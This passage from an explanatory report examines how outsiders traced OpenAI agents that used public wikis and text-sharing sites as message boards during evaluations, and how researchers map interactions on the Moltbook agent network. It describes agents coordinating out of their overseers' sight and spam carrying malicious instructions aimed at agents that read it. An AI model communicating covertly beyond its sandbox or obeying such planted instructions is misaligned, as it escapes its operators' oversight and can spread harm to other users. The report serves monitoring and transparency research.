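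The groups could still have a common cause. Agents first tried to edit a public wiki on 11 May, one day before an agent left the first known note in OpenAI's internal package store. Willison asks how so many agents found the same obscure wiki and suggests that training may have taught later agents where to look, though nobody has confirmed this. If he is right, a graph of the posts would miss this influence, as it would for the July agents.

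### What the outsiders could not see

The posts contain no chain of thought, so the researchers had to infer why the agents acted as they did. The agents also chose their own names, so the researchers could not use the names to count them. In July, investigators who had transcripts could trace most messages to their writers.

Short posts can also be missing from the record, because DSEwiki reliably keeps only edits of more than 64 characters, and another wiki the agents used reliably keeps only those of more than 100. As a result, the team could not recover a few deleted pages. A reply such as "Confirmed, the second answer is 14.2" could be lost too. Missing replies would be especially harmful to a graph of who influenced whom, because a reply is often the only public sign that an agent read something.

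Nolan reports that by 9 September, researchers had found signs of the agents on at least 12 more websites, with activity before and after the period covered in the original report. The agents had made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher and had used simple text-sharing sites to exchange more than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa.

Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers search for agent activity on more websites. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, gave the published posts to his own AI agent and had it look for the same odd names and repeated phrases. A group he belongs to says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most of the finds are only a handful of posts, much of the activity lacks independent confirmation, and the volunteers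 have not linked most of the new sites to any company. Because their method looks for similarities to known agents, it would miss agents that used ordinary names and wrote in a different style.

### OpenAI's response

When the report came out, OpenAI first said that it could not respond to findings it had not been able to review. Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, cite people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet. Four people also told them that people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to investigate the broader pattern. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

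On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wikis as message boards and said it needed to be more open about such incidents. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the company said it had historically treated misaligned behaviour as a research question, to be covered in research publications, and promised a disclosure framework within weeks. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not immediately answer questions about what it had known or why it had waited.

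The visits to the wiki suggest that some employees knew by 21 June, almost 11 weeks before publication. On 26 June, visitors came from 33 addresses linked to OpenAI. The next day, the company's responders traced an alert about unusual network activity to evaluations and decided not to stop the run. It is unclear whether they knew about the wiki.

### How researchers draw Moltbook's graph

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026. Gizmodo's *AI Agents Have Their Own Social Network Now* describes it as a Reddit-style site started by Matt Schlicht, the head of Octane AI. Agents write posts, comment and reply to comments, while people can officially only watch. Within days the site had about 1.6 million accounts.

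Researchers have drawn its interaction graph in several ways. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), a comment adds an edge from the commenter to the post's author, and a reply adds one from the replier to the commenter. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) uses both a directed comment graph and a co-participation graph, which connects accounts that take part in the same discussions. These methods can produce very different graphs. If 100 accounts comment on one post and never address one another, a comment graph has 100 edges, all pointing to the post's author. Linking every pair of commenters instead gives 4,950 edges and makes the accounts look like a tightly knit group, even though they may never have read one another's comments.

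The arrows in a comment graph also point opposite to the flow of information they indicate. If agent X replies to agent Y, X has presumably received Y's text, so information passed from Y to X, but Y may never open the reply. To trace how a malicious instruction spread, analysts should therefore reverse the arrows before looking for time-respecting paths.

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found that only 6.5 per cent of comments received a reply. Agents may have read the others, but the discussion contains no direct evidence that they did.

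### Reciprocity and concentration

Reciprocity is the share of edges that have a matching edge in the opposite direction. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* reports a reciprocity of 19.7 per cent, compared with 30 to 70 per cent in some human social networks. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), which covers 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments, reports that reciprocity among autonomous agents was 23 times lower than in human networks. If its human baseline were also 30 to 70 per cent, reciprocity among the agents would be about 1 to 3 per cent.

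Part of the gap may come from how the studies define reciprocity. Suppose X comments on Y's post and Y replies to the comment. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* draws an edge for a reply to any content, so this exchange is reciprocal. *The Moltbook Illusion* describes reciprocity in terms of comments on posts. If only those count, the exchange is not reciprocal unless Y also comments on one of X's posts. Both studies find low reciprocity, but anyone using a fixed threshold for monitoring would need to know which definition it was based on.

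Activity was also very uneven. In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, the average account replied to 11.7 others but the median account replied to one, because a few accounts replied to a great many. Replies received were spread more evenly, and the median account got replies from six others. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found that the busiest author wrote 6,384 posts in 15 days, an average of one every 3.4 minutes around the clock. About 13 per cent of authors posted on all 15 days.

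There is less evidence on change over time. Most of these graph studies appeared within weeks of the launch, so they describe how the network began. *The Moltbook Illusion* measured how quickly conversations died out, and few got far. Activity halved every 0.58 levels of reply in threads that people had seeded and every 0.72 levels in autonomous threads. If the decline is steady, about 30 per cent of the activity survives each further level in the seeded threads and about 38 per cent in the autonomous ones.

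### How much people wrote or steered

People can influence a Moltbook account in at least three ways. They can write the agent's general instructions, tell it what to post, or use the account themselves without any agent.

According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of manipulation on Moltbook, agents normally follow configuration files in which their owners set out their beliefs, personality and posting rules. This could be a simple explanation for low reciprocity, because an agent told to comment on new posts, but not to check for answers, will rarely return a comment. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) acknowledges that such configuration choices may explain some of its results, and describes Moltbook as a hybrid of people and AI rather than a self-organising society of agents.

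*The Moltbook Illusion* tries to detect the second kind of influence from the timing of posts. Many Moltbook agents run on a schedule, so they post at regular intervals unless a person prompts them in between. One measure of regularity is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their average. It is about 0.02 for intervals of 4, 4.1, 3.9 and 4 hours, and about 0.9 for intervals of 0.2, 9, 1 and 6 hours. Using its timing method, the study attributes the most famous Moltbook stories, such as agents claiming to be conscious, overwhelmingly to accounts with signs of human involvement.

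The method can err in both directions. A person can write a post and have software publish it on schedule, and an agent that responds to events may post irregularly without human help. Timing is better evidence of whether a person intervened than of who wrote the post.

The third kind also occurred. *When Agents Talk* reports that people got past the site's checks that users were agents and used accounts to send large amounts of spam, some of it containing malicious instructions for agents that read it. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* did not check whether its accounts belonged to agents, and limits its conclusions to text that looks agent-written.

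The best argument on the other side is the volume of comments. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* argues that they appeared too fast for people to have written them all, and reports that the author's own agent produced similar ones when asked. But it warns that any particularly interesting post may have started with a person. Both points can be true, because the posts readers share are not a random sample. If people prompted 1 per cent of all posts but half of the striking ones, a reader who had seen only screenshots would badly misjudge Moltbook.

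Human involvement may even have grown more important as the novelty wore off. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) interviewed people who run Moltbook agents about how they keep posts novel despite "semantic collapse", the tendency of agents' posts to become alike. Varied posts are therefore weak evidence that the agents themselves are inventive. The graph studies still describe how accounts on Moltbook behave, but to learn how agents behave when left alone, a researcher would have to run agents with known instructions and no human prompts.

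### Names, operators and readers

Attribution poses a different problem in each case. One company ran the agents on the wiki, and outsiders had to find out which company it was. The agents on Moltbook have many owners, most of them unknown. About a week after the launch, only about 16,500 accounts, roughly 1 per cent, had been matched to a human creator.

One owner may also run many accounts, which distorts most measures of a network. Suppose 100 accounts each write 1 per cent of the posts, but one person controls 40 of them. The sum of the squared shares is 0.01 by account and about 0.17 by owner, so participation looks even although one person's accounts write 40 per cent of the posts.

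On both the wiki and Moltbook, writing is much easier to observe than reading. The wiki's public data included requests from OpenAI's fetching tool, which show that something opened a page after an edit. But many agents share that tool, so a request does not identify the reader. On Moltbook, researchers mostly have to rely on replies to tell whether an agent read a post. Outsiders can prove some contacts between agents, but the lack of an observed contact is no evidence that two agents never communicated.

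### What a platform would have to publish

Suppose outsiders want to check that no agent on a platform repeats a malicious instruction after reading it in another agent's post. They would need the following data:

| Data | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| Every version of every post, including short and deleted ones, with the server's time | What each account wrote, and in what order |
| Which agent received which version, and when | Whether an agent had read the instruction before repeating it |
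| A lasting pseudonym for each running agent and each owner | Whether the repetitions came from separate agents with separate owners |
| A label on posts that a person wrote or requested | Whether the agent repeated the instruction on its own |
| Known gaps in the log | Whether a clean result could be due to missing data |

The platform can record posts and reads itself, but it relies on owners to report the labels, and a spammer has a strong incentive to lie. Owners' pseudonyms are also unreliable if one person can register under several identities.

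As with agent identifiers, the main objection to publishing what agents read is privacy. A platform could give the full log only to vetted researchers, or change the pseudonyms every month. Changing them would protect owners better but would hide cases where an agent read an instruction one month and repeated it the next.

Even a complete log covers only one website. An agent may read an instruction on Moltbook and pass it on by email, and the wiki agents spread their messages over several sites. To check whether agents follow the rule that OpenAI's agents broke, outsiders would need a record of everything the agents sent to the internet, which only the company that runs the agents and controls their connection can supply.
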